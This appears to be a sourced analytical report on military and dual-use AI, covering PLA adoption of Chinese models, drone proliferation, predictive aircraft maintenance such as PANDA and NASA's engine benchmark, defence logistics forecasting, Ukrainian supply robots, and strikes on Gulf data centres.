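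PLA buyers have since turned to Chinese models. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a request for a DeepSeek system that would translate, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for DeepSeek in a command system for a cluster of unmanned vehicles. In May 2026 the PLA named four Chinese model families that had to work on an internal network without internet access, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a summary of a US congressional report.

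A tender shows what a unit wants, but not whether anyone delivered it or whether it works. The congressional investigators did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The evidence of use in engineering offices is firmer. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a senior aircraft designer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that the design team was using DeepSeek.

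Jamestown cites PLA experts who wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms and that the "more compact" V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. These assessments need some caution too, because R1 and V3 are the same size, 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, either model would fill 671 gigabytes of memory, and the largest Jetson Orin has 64, so a small drone can't carry the full version of either.

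Engineers can get round the size limit by distillation, in which they collect a large model's outputs and train a smaller model to reproduce them. In July 2026 a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military-linked researchers used the method widely, including on American models that are not open-weight. A PLA cyber and intelligence unit had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could run inside military networks. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video after losing its link. The smaller model acquires only selected abilities, but these can be enough for a drone that has to recognise ships.

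### From military research to civilian products

Technology also moves from armed forces to civilians, as satellite navigation did. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across the Mojave Desert, but no entrant got further than about 12 kilometres. Five vehicles finished the next year's course. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team from Stanford, later started Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. Congress had wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015, but the armed forces missed that target by a wide margin. The civilian problem turned out to be easier because city streets have maps, lanes and drivers who mostly want to avoid a collision.

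Some projects now aim at both military and civilian use from the start. STEADFAST, a Dutch research project, develops drone swarms for soldiers and first responders. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) warns that data, algorithms and categories move between the two uses, and argues that designers should build in early limits on what a system can be used for. Software that detects people in rubble could help a rescue team find survivors or an infantry unit find targets.

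### The Defense Innovation Unit

The Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Unit in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy from companies that normally avoid defence work. The unit publishes a problem, invites short proposals, and aims to sign a prototype contract within two or three months. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order it in quantity without holding another competition. A normal procurement takes years, and a start-up may run out of money while it waits.

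The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit reported that roughly half of its completed prototype projects had led to production by 2023. That is a good rate for experimental technology, but a production contract may be small. Congress gave the unit close to $1 billion for 2024, just over 0.1% of the defence budget. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2025 that the unit had no adequate process for measuring progress towards its current goals. The unit also led the Replicator drone programme, which fell far short of its target.

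Buying from a commercial company doesn't guarantee a useful weapon either. The unit had approved drones made by Skydio, an American company, for military buyers. But Skydio's chief executive admitted to The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that its earlier model had not done well on the front line in Ukraine. Russian jamming was much stronger than anything a civilian customer would face.

### Military-civil fusion

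In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. The policy of military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping has since expanded, focuses more on bringing civilian technology and competition into defence.

The best public test of the policy is McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University. They gathered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and studied the 338 organisations that won at least two. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than state-owned firms or research institutions did. But 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned firms or defence-linked institutes, and state-owned firms won the most valuable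 contracts.

The 2,090 notices that listed a price total a modest $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, though the data exclude classified purchases.

McFaul and colleagues also found that private companies won 61% of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned firms won 63%. They take this as a sign of real competition, but the evidence is weak. The notices list only the three strongest bids, and the comparison covers only organisations that had already won twice, so it leaves out the many companies that tried and failed. Some of the private companies also have close ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA a complete combat drone, has received large investments from regional governments.

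Private firms seem to do better with newer software. Jamestown found that they won most of the PLA contracts for tools built on DeepSeek. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a company of 266 people in China's coal belt. In February 2026 the PLA barred the company from bidding for a year for submitting falsified documents, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026). The contracts look more like an ordinary procurement market, with favoured suppliers and some cheating, than a system in which the PLA can commandeer any Chinese company's technology, which is what military-civil fusion is sometimes taken to mean. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy caused the growth in private suppliers, which also coincided with a boom in China's technology sector.

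### Do armed groups gain as much as states?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons. Camera drones are on sale even to groups that could never build a missile.

Several armed groups have used drones in attacks. In October 2016, a booby-trapped Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. During the battle for Mosul, the group dropped small bombs from commercial quadcopters, and an American general later recalled that the Iraqi advance nearly halted on a day when the group had about 70 drones in the air. Hamas used small drones to disable observation posts on the Gaza border on 7 October 2023. Rebels in Myanmar used drones to help overrun army bases that autumn, and armed groups in Colombia and Mexico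 have used them against police and rivals.

There is far less public evidence that armed groups use AI to guide weapons. Most published cases of these groups using AI involve propaganda, such as generated images and translated videos. That could change quickly because modules that lock onto a target are now cheap.

States may keep the advantage in drone warfare because drones need extensive support. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that drone warfare demands industry, organisation and infrastructure that few possess. Their argument mainly concerned large military aircraft, and small drones have weakened it without refuting it. The Islamic State needed buyers in several countries and its own workshops to keep its drones flying, and its attacks dwindled as it lost territory. In Myanmar, the army responded to the rebels' early success by acquiring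 Chinese drones and jammers and forming its own drone units. The Houthis in Yemen have some of the most capable long-range drones of any armed group, but they have had Iran's help.

OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025) argues that cheap technology multiplies the power of outnumbered forces, and gives Operation Spiderweb as an example. The autopilot used in that attack was free to anyone, but very few armed groups could have organised the rest. Ukraine's state security service spent 18 months planning the attack and smuggled the drones deep into Russia.

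AI could reduce one of these advantages, training. If the hit rates CSIS reported from Ukraine held elsewhere, a group with 100 drones would get about 75 hits with guidance modules instead of 12. An army with the same module would gain by the same factor, so the balance between them may hardly change in a long war. But in a surprise attack on a crowd or a power station, the number of hits matters more than the balance. Skilled people also move between wars. In 2025 Mexican intelligence reportedly warned Ukraine that cartel members had joined its foreign volunteers to learn to fly attack drones.

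Models spread more easily than drones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, compares Chinese open-weight models with cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI, which American police forces and farmers adopted before Washington restricted new ones. It argues that models are harder to trace, because users can download one once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The committees' Republican chairmen want tighter limits on Chinese AI, but the technical point is sound and applies equally to American open-weight models. An armed group can download the same DeepSeek model as the PLA, but it would still lack the PLA's satellite images and intercepted signals, which a military model needs to find targets.

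## Predictive maintenance in airlines and armed forces

Airlines and air forces both lose flights when parts break without warning, and they use much the same methods to prevent this. Predictive maintenance means servicing a part when data suggest it will soon fail, instead of on a fixed schedule or after failure. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, illustrates these options with a tyre. A motor pool can run the tyre until it bursts, which may also damage the suspension. It can replace the tyre every 30,000 miles, worn or not. Or it can combine sensor readings with past records to replace the tyre shortly before it would fail. At the time of the audit, American forces spent nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining weapon systems, mostly using the first two approaches.

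### From sensor readings to a work order

A jet engine's sensors record temperatures, pressures, shaft speeds and fuel flow. These readings change far more with altitude, throttle and weather than with wear, so the software first estimates what a healthy engine would show in the same conditions and subtracts that from the actual readings. If a healthy engine's exhaust would be at 600°C and this engine's is at 615°C, the extra 15 degrees suggest that wear is making the engine burn more fuel for the same thrust.

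The software then combines several such differences into a health indicator, for example a number that starts at 1 for a new engine and reaches 0 at failure. It uses the indicator's change over time to estimate the remaining useful life, which is the operating time or number of cycles (usually flights) left before the part fails. If the indicator has dropped from 0.5 to 0.4 in the last 50 flights and keeps falling at that rate, the engine has 200 flights left. Wear usually speeds up, though, so assuming a constant rate tends to overestimate the remaining life. Neural networks can learn the shape of the indicator's curve from engines that have already failed, and many estimate the remaining life directly from the readings.

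A planner compares the estimate with the date of the next check, orders the part, reserves a hangar and issues a work order. After the replacement, a technician should inspect the old part. Without that inspection, nobody can tell whether the warning was right, because the part was removed before it could fail.

### NASA's simulated engines

Complete records of engines running to failure are rare because operators work to prevent failures, and the companies that have such records seldom share them. Since 2008, civilian and military researchers have therefore relied on public data that NASA produced with C-MAPSS, a computer simulation of a large commercial jet engine. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* describes how each simulated engine starts with a random amount of wear, after which its airflow and efficiency decline exponentially until it fails.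 The test records stop some time before failure, and a model has to predict how many cycles were left.

NASA's scoring rule treats a late warning as worse than an early one. If d is the predicted remaining life minus the true one, then, as *FedCMAPSS* (2026) sets it out,

penalty = e^(−d/13) − 1, if d is negative (the warning is early)

penalty = e^(d/10) − 1, if d is zero or positive (the warning is late)

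The score is the sum over all engines, and lower is better. (*Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) prints the same formula but calls underestimates "late", which reverses its meaning.)

| Size of error | Penalty if early | Penalty if late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cycles | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 20 cycles | 3.7 | 6.4 |
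| 50 cycles | 45.8 | 147.4 |

One prediction that is 50 cycles late adds as much penalty to the score as 86 predictions that are 10 cycles late. *A Novel Preprocessing-Driven Approach to Remaining Useful Life (RUL) Prediction* (2026) warns that a few large errors can therefore dominate the score. Researchers usually also report the root mean square error, which measures the typical error in cycles and weights early and late predictions equally.

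On that measure, progress on the easiest data has slowed. In 2018 Xiang Li and colleagues reported an error of 12.6 cycles on the simplest of the four original datasets and 23.3 on the hardest, which mixes six flight conditions and two kinds of fault. In 2022 Zhizheng Zhang and colleagues published a network that reduced these errors to about 11 and 18. An error of 11 cycles does not mean that a model can predict a failure 300 flights ahead, because researchers commonly count any remaining life above about 125 cycles as 125. They do this because the sensors on a healthy engine show little about when serious wear will begin.

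Much recent work aims to make the test more realistic. Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions*, simulated failures in a small fleet under realistic flight conditions. *CruiseBench* (2026) takes the cruising part of those flights and gives the model only the flight conditions and measurable sensor readings, leaving out the simulator's internal health values, which no real engine reports.

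*Predictive Maintenance* (2026) applies NASA's function to a model for combat aircraft engines, on the grounds that a late warning may lead to a failure in flight, whereas an early one only wastes a part and some money. That holds for an airline with plenty of spares, but in an air force short of them, an early replacement can use up a part that another aircraft needs.

### When to replace a part

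Suppose that replacing a part early costs $20,000 and that a failure in service costs $200,000, including the new part, the damage and the cancelled flights. If p is the chance of failure before the next check, waiting costs p × $200,000 on average. A simple rule is to replace the part when that exceeds $20,000, or

p > cost of early replacement / cost of failure = 20,000 / 200,000 = 10%

In wartime a failure may also abort a mission or strand an aircraft within the enemy's reach. If this raises the cost of failure to $2 million, the threshold falls to 1%.

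To apply the rule, planners have to turn an estimate of remaining life into a probability of failure. Suppose a model predicts that a part will last 60 more flights, its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 flights, and the next check is 30 flights away. The part will fail before the check only if the prediction is at least 30 flights too high, and the chance of that is about 7%. An airline would wait, and an air force at war would replace the part. If the standard deviation were 10 flights, the chance would be about 0.1% and both could wait.

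Lowering the threshold means replacing many more parts. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 aircraft, each carries one such part. The part has a 0.5% chance of failing before the next check in 80 of the aircraft, a 3% chance in 15, and a 20% chance in five. At the 10% threshold, mechanics replace five parts and prevent one failure on average. At 1%, they replace 20 parts and prevent 1.45 failures. The 15 extra replacements cost $300,000 and prevent 0.45 failures, which is worth $900,000 in wartime but only $90,000 in peacetime. Under either threshold, most of the replaced parts would have lasted until the next check, so a high share of false positives does not by itself show that the model is poor or the decision unwise.

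The simple rule counts the full $20,000 as a saving from waiting, although the operator will usually have to replace the part later anyway and gains only some extra use of the old one. If that extra use is a tenth of the part's life, worth $2,000, and a failure costs $180,000 more than a planned replacement, the threshold is about 1% even in peacetime (2,000 / 180,000). The rule also considers one part at a time, although opening an engine once to change three parts is cheaper than opening it three times. It assumes that the probability is accurate, that mechanics have time for the work and that they introduce no new fault while doing it. It also leaves out the crew's lives unless someone assigns them a monetary value.

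It also assumes that early replacement costs the same in wartime as in peacetime. If the part is the last spare on the base, or the aircraft misses an important mission while in the hangar, that cost might also rise, to $200,000, and the threshold would return to 10%.

### An airline programme and PANDA

Delta Air Lines, which has one of the best-known predictive programmes, reported that flights it cancelled for maintenance reasons fell from about 5,600 in 2010 to 55 in 2018. It was also renewing its fleet in those years, so prediction was not the only cause of the drop. Another airline told GAO that more than 95% of its maintenance prompts were valid, and another company estimated that prediction had cut disruptions by 30–50%. GAO did not test either figure.

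The 95% figure does not show whether a "valid" prompt means that the part would soon have failed or only that it showed some wear, or how many failures came without a prompt. In the example of 100 aircraft, an operator that waited until it was 95% sure of a failure would replace nothing and suffer all the failures.

The US Air Force's counterpart is PANDA, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, which it developed with the software company C3 AI. The Air Force's official page, *PANDA*, describes two methods. One predicts failures from a component's failure history, which works even without a useful sensor. The other models a system from the aircraft's sensor readings and looks for declining performance.

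The Air Force made PANDA its official system for predictive maintenance in 2023. By then, according to Hardin's *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*, 16 aircraft communities were using it and it "routinely" generated over 30,000 recommendations and alerts. Hardin, writing for the Air Force office that runs PANDA, does not give the period this covers, the number that mechanics acted on or the number that were right. PANDA's false alarm rate therefore can't be compared with the airline's.

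C3 AI (2025) announced that the Air Force had raised the ceiling of the company's contract from $100 million to $450 million, through October 2029. The ceiling is only the most that the Air Force may order. A few days later, C3 AI announced that the first order under the new ceiling was worth $13 million.

An airline can judge its predictive maintenance programme more easily than the Air Force can, because it flies to a published timetable and can count cancellations and delays every day. An air force in peacetime mostly needs aircraft to be ready for missions that may never come, and it has several definitions of "ready".

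### What auditors found

The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002 and told the services to begin using it in 2007. When GAO reviewed their progress in 2022, most of the work was recent. Drawing partly on an audit by the DOD Inspector General (2022), GAO found that none of the services regularly replaced parts based on forecasts, although they had some successes.

| Aircraft | Reported effect | Who reported it |
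|---|---|---|
| UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million avoided over six years | Army |
| H-1 helicopters | An estimated 29 emergency landings avoided | Navy |
| F/A-18 fighters and related jets | About 80% fewer episodes of pilots impaired by lack of oxygen or pressure changes | Navy |
| Eight C-5 transports | $1.2 million and 84 hours of unscheduled work avoided in under two years | Air Force officials |
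| Ten B-1 bombers | $5 million saved in two years | Air Force officials |

The services supplied these figures, and GAO repeated them without confirming them. Avoided costs are estimates of what would have happened otherwise, and they can be too high. The C-5 figures work out at about $14,000 per hour of unscheduled work, so most of the saving must come from something other than labour. The Navy was also changing oxygen and cabin-pressure equipment on its jets, which probably accounts for some of the 80%. Army officials were confident that prediction helped but acknowledged that they could not show cause and effect.

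False alarms had already damaged trust. In the Navy's first trial aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the maintenance prompts, partly because the algorithms were wrong. In a second trial on the same ship, after corrections and some coaching, the crew acted on more of them. Unlike reviewers of AI-proposed targets, who tend to accept too much, these sailors rejected nearly everything, perhaps because each prompt meant extra work on a machine that still ran.

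Since 2022, the services have improved how they organise predictive maintenance much more than they have improved the evidence of its results. GAO made 16 recommendations, and its status list shows that the services had carried out nine by January 2026. Eight of the 16 were about putting someone in charge and writing a plan, and the services had completed seven of those. The other eight were about setting metrics and monitoring results. The Navy had completed two of those and the other services none. The Air Force had promised metrics by December 2025 and monitoring procedures by June 2026, but had sent no update.

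The Air Force's overall readiness worsened as PANDA spread. The average mission capable rate, which counts aircraft that can perform at least one of their missions, fell from 71.24% in fiscal 2022 to 67.15% in fiscal 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years*. Aircraft were ageing and parts were short, so the decline doesn't prove that PANDA failed, and the rate might have fallen further without it. But any gain was too small to offset those problems.

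In 2021, the Air Force began an "All-in" effort to apply predictive maintenance to the KC-135 refuelling tanker. But GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026) reports that the tanker missed its availability standard in every year from fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2025. Maintainers mainly blamed missing parts, and a correct forecast is of little use when a unit can't get the replacement. Some aircraft stood idle for months.

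In November 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force’s New Sustainment Plan* reported that the Air Force was copying the Navy's approach to deal with "stubbornly low readiness rates".

### Why models transfer imperfectly

Boeing based the Air Force's newest tanker, the KC-46A, on its 767 airliner, but airline experience was a poor guide to which parts would wear out. Officials told GAO that critical parts failed much earlier than expected because military use is harder on them. One of these parts is the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies power when the main engines are off. In Aviation Week's *Watchdog Report Details KC-135, KC-46 Readiness Issues* (2026), a maintainer explains that airlines keep the unit running almost constantly, while tanker crews keep switching it off and on. If each start does much of the damage, a model trained on airline data to predict the unit's life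 in running hours would rely on the wrong measure.

Military fleets also produce few failures to learn from. Suppose a part fails once in 10,000 flight hours. An airline with 300 aircraft that each fly 3,500 hours a year would have about 105 failures a year. An air force with 100 aircraft that each fly 500 hours would have five, so it would need 21 years to record as many. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) derives how the number of complete wear histories a model needs depends on how a part degrades. Good maintenance makes complete histories rarer, because when mechanics replace a part in time, its record stops before failure.

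Restrictions on data make the shortage worse. Roza (2026) reports in *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a ‘revolution’ in aircraft maintenance* that when the Air Force bought the C-130J transport from Lockheed Martin, it did not buy access to the detailed system data, because it believed the aircraft could diagnose itself. But the fault messages were about as helpful as a car's "check engine" light. Airmen resorted to "swaptronics", which means replacing the part most likely to be faulty, then the next most likely, at tens of thousands of dollars each. In one case they replaced every part in a system.

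Airmen have since built their own tool, AMATS, which reads the fault data, traces the cause and forecasts when the fault may return. Roza reports that the tool has saved $180 million but does not explain the calculation. Much of the benefit seems to come from diagnosing existing faults, which is easier than predicting future ones.

Federated learning could ease the restrictions, because each operator trains a model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model. *FedCMAPSS* provides a standard test of this method with simulated engines. The shared changes can still leak information about the records, so an air force that does not want to reveal how hard it flies its aircraft may refuse to share even those.

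### Readiness as combat power and as a target

Civilian and military maintenance increasingly depend on the same suppliers. *StandardAero wins USAF predictive maintenance deal for F100-220 engines* (Singsit, 2026) reports that StandardAero, which overhauls airliner engines, won an Air Force award in October 2026 to apply its prediction tools to the F100-220. That engine powers F-15 and F-16 fighters.

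Predictive maintenance software adds combat power without controlling any weapons. A squadron of 24 fighters can send up 16 if 67% of them are ready, and 18 if 75% are, without new aircraft or pilots. More working tankers also let fighters fly farther. The software can also influence which aircraft go to war. The Air Force lists the ability to "select/deploy the most reliable force package" among PANDA's benefits, and Lockheed Martin's *HercFusion* promotes the company's C-130J software as a way to choose the best aircraft to deploy.

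A maintenance model does not identify, select or attack targets, so none of the definitions of an autonomous weapon covers it. Limiting its use would also lead to avoidable deaths. The US Army told GAO that sensors on an Apache helicopter had detected a failing gearbox that might have caused a crash within hours and killed two people. Predictive maintenance protects the crew but also keeps the helicopter available for attacks. Engineers can't separate these benefits, so export officials have to judge the buyer rather than the technology.

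Maintenance data are also valuable to an enemy. A stolen copy of PANDA's records could reveal which aircraft can fly, which part is keeping the rest grounded and roughly how long a unit could keep up intensive operations. PANDA is also supposed to help the Air Force move parts to where it will need them, so a sudden shipment of tanker parts to one base might reveal a plan. Users must show a "need to know" before they get an account. Several allies that fly the F-35 also objected to how much data its logistics system sent to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and the programme developed ways for them to withhold some of it.

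The Pentagon now treats even average readiness rates as sensitive. It had GAO remove the tankers' rates from the public version of the 2026 audit, and Aviation Week reports that the Air Force has stopped publishing mission-capable rates for its aircraft. Yet that same month, GAO published the F-35's rate, which had fallen from 66.8% in 2021 to 44.1% in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. There is a real case for keeping the readiness of particular units secret, but an annual average for a whole fleet would help an enemy much less, and without it the public can't judge whether PANDA is worth the money.

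An intruder who can change the data could do more harm than one who only reads them. A lower threshold for replacing parts lets an attacker cause false alarms with a smaller change. In the example of 100 aircraft, suppose an attacker adds one percentage point to every estimated chance of failure. At the peacetime threshold of 10%, mechanics still replace five parts. At the wartime threshold of 1%, all 100 parts now exceed the limit, including the 80 healthy ones. Mechanics would need 100 spares instead of 20, and might ground the fleet until the spares arrived.

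Mechanics would probably become suspicious if an attacker made the software call for the same part on every aircraft in one week. Lowering a few estimates of wear so that worn parts keep flying would be harder to notice and more dangerous. No military has publicly confirmed an attack of either kind on a predictive maintenance system. The simplest defences predate AI. Airlines and armed forces can keep scheduled inspections of parts whose failure could kill, examine the parts they remove, and store the raw sensor readings where someone who breaks into the prediction software can't alter them.

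## Supply and transport systems shared by civilians and armed forces

The US Air Force found with its tankers that warnings of part failures are of little use without spares. Shops, parcel carriers and armed forces all have to forecast demand, decide how much stock to keep, and choose delivery routes. They use much the same mathematics for this, and often the same ports, aircraft and data centres.

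### When to reorder

A demand forecast estimates future orders, usually from past ones. Planners use it to set a reorder point, the stock level at which they order more. The remaining stock has to last through the lead time, which is the wait between order and delivery, with a safety margin in case demand is higher than usual:

reorder point = average daily demand × lead time + k × σ × √(lead time)

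Here σ is the standard deviation of daily demand, and k reflects how much risk the planner accepts. If demand follows a bell curve, a k of 1.65 leaves about a 5% chance of running out before the delivery arrives. The formula uses the square root of the lead time because busy and quiet days partly cancel out over a long wait.

Suppose a depot issues an average of 10 parts a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and deliveries take nine days. It should reorder when stock falls to 10 × 9 + 1.65 × 4 × 3, or about 110 parts. If a war then makes demand more erratic, raising the standard deviation to 12, and deliveries take 25 days, the reorder point rises to 10 × 25 + 1.65 × 12 × 5, or about 349 parts.

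A model trained in peacetime would still set the reorder point at 110. That stock lasts 11 days on average, so the depot would have none left for the last two weeks before the delivery. The chance of running out rises from 5% to about 99%, with no change in average demand. The main cause is the longer lead time, which by itself would raise the required reorder point to 283, whereas the more erratic demand alone would raise it only to 149. In a real war average demand would probably rise too, and if it doubled, the depot would have to reorder at 599.

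The formula works in both cases, but the peacetime records contain the wrong inputs for war, and collecting more of those records doesn't help. Planners can instead enter assumed wartime values and hold the extra stock in advance. For a $1,000 part, the extra stock would tie up about $239,000 at this one depot.

### Forecasting at the Defense Logistics Agency

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) supplies American forces with most of their consumable items, from food and fuel to spare parts. *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026) reports that 80% of the DLA's five million items average zero orders a year, and that 70% of the items it stocks take suppliers more than six months to deliver.

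The agency's forecasts have been poor. According to Bella, repeating past demand is 50% accurate, three percentage points better than the agency's published forecast. The armed services also send the agency their own forecasts. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023) found that the Army's were 20% accurate in fiscal 2021. The Army overstated its needs for some parts by $202 million and ordered $148 million of others that it had not forecast. Auditors later found both errors in the stocks for the M88 recovery vehicle, according to *IG tells Army to keep a better eye on spare parts* (Minadeo, 2025).

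Some of the difficulty comes from the bullwhip effect, in which steady use at the front looks increasingly erratic further up the supply chain. If the Army uses ten parts a week but orders 130 once a quarter, the agency sees a spike in demand four times a year. With access to the weekly figures, it could hold a few weeks of safety stock instead of several quarters' worth. Bella describes one project that shares such data and two that use machine learning.

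| Project | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Army usage data for Bradley fighting vehicle parts | Accuracy up 8% for fast-moving items, no gain for almost 80% of items | Simulation, then live from July 2025 for items that benefited |
| Several forecasting algorithms combined | Accuracy up 3.5%, over-forecasting down $102 million across 50,000 items | Simulation |
| Machine learning on ten years of purchases to predict lead times | Error expected to fall by 32 days | Planners changed 165,000 lead times in March 2025 |

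The lead-time project is probably the most valuable of the three, because the reorder point depends heavily on lead time. But those ten years did not include a war on the scale the agency is preparing for, so the project's estimates could fail in the same way the peacetime model did in the example.

In its *DLA Fiscal 2025 Annual Report*, the Defense Logistics Agency promised 85% accuracy for weapon systems by the end of fiscal 2026. That target is far higher than these gains, though the agency may not measure accuracy as Bella does. The agency fills 87.7% of KC-135 tanker requirements, according to the same report. At that rate, if a repair needs five different parts and their availability is independent, all five are in stock only about half the time.

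The Defense Logistics Agency has gone further in automating office work. It had 182 active software bots in fiscal 2025 and credits them with saving 254,000 hours of work a year, equivalent to about 120 full-time staff. By September 2026, nearly 200 bots based on AI agents were running autonomously, according to Konkel (2026), in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*.

Commercial forecasters have reported larger gains on easier problems. In a 2020 contest to predict Walmart's daily sales, five teams beat the benchmark by 20%, but Walmart sells most of its goods far more often than anyone orders a spare part for an old bomber. Bella also notes that some businesses have cut inventory by as much as 35% by planning all their warehouses together. An equivalent cut for the agency would be almost $6 billion. That comparison may not carry over fully to an armed force, because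 in a war it would need some of the stock that looks surplus in peacetime.

### Routes that an enemy can't predict

Routing software assigns each leg of a journey a value, such as travel time or fuel use, and searches for the combination of legs with the lowest total. The parcel carrier UPS has estimated that its system, ORION, saves about 100 million miles of driving a year. Armed forces were early users of such tools. In the 1991 Gulf War, American planners used a program called DART to schedule up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at once. DARPA said that DART alone had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI.

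A parcel van can take the fastest route every day, but a supply convoy that does so is easy to ambush. Suppose four roads lead to a base and take two, three, three and four hours, and the enemy can watch only one of them. A convoy that always takes the two-hour road will soon meet an ambush there. If it picks a road at random, the average trip takes three hours and the chance of an ambush falls to one in four.

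DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026) reports that General Randall Reed, head of US Transportation Command, calls just-in-time delivery a "self-induced vulnerability" and wants AI to help the military move away from it. He proposes randomised routes and "push" logistics, sending supplies before units ask for them. Push logistics relies even more on forecasts, since no orders arrive to correct them. Reed also warned that an enemy could manipulate the algorithms, and named scarce data and flawed synthetic data as unsolved problems. *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (Hlad, 2026) reports that the Marines were testing a "logistics decision engine" for the region in August.

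Random routes help only while the enemy can't watch every road. Near the front in Ukraine, drones can watch nearly all of them.

### Supply robots in Ukraine

Russian drones now keep ordinary vehicles from reaching many Ukrainian positions, so brigades send small ground robots to deliver supplies and bring out the wounded. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, and that the vast majority were simple supply runs. PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* reports that robots make up to 90% of frontline supply runs in some formations.

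These figures come from the Ukrainian side, and units earn points towards new equipment for each mission they log, so they have a reason to count every trip. The figures also don't include how much the robots carried. One soldier told the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that a single robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move. At that rate, about 1,750 robots could have completed all of October's missions. Yet Ukraine planned to contract 25,000 robots in the first half of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. Many may not have arrived by October, and others may not last long or may make far fewer trips.

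People steer most of these robots remotely, so they are not autonomous. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that one drove almost 20 kilometres in November with nobody steering. Soldiers had scanned the route beforehand, and during the drive the crew could watch for mines and drones instead of steering. Many civilian self-driving cars also rely on detailed maps, but shelling can make a map of a military route outdated overnight. A single successful drive doesn't show how often the robot would get through. Aircraft have an easier task because they face fewer obstacles. Between 2011 and 2014, unmanned K-MAX helicopters delivered about 2,000 tonnes of cargo to US Marines in Afghanistan.

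Russia and Ukraine attack each other's supply robots. Ukraine claims that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ones in 2026 and forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. But *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's count since 2022 is only 3,213. The larger figure may include robots that Ukraine damaged but did not destroy.

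### Dependence on civilian carriers and clouds

Armed forces depend on civilian companies for transport and communications. The Pentagon has agreements with airlines that let it use their aircraft in an emergency. Under these agreements, 18 airliners from six airlines moved people evacuated from Afghanistan in August 2021. The Port of Rotterdam, Europe's largest, said in 2025 that it would reserve space for ships with military cargo. Ukrainian units rely on Starlink, a commercial satellite network, and lost their connection along the whole front when the network failed worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025.

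Cloud computing, in which customers rent computers in a provider's data centres, has become just as important. The Pentagon's cloud programme runs on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps, according to Fortune (2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Amazon hosts the Maven targeting system. It also reports that Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield software in which units log their robots' missions, runs on a public cloud. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that only commercial providers can currently handle data on the scale modern forces need.

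### The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged, apparently by a nearby strike. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, and Amazon urged its customers to back up their data in other regions.

Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep operating in one if another fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, more than the usual backup arrangements could handle. Lawfare reports outages at banks, payment platforms and consumer apps across the Gulf. SMEX, a digital rights group, describes further damage in Bahrain in March and April, and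 cites reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centres in Tehran.

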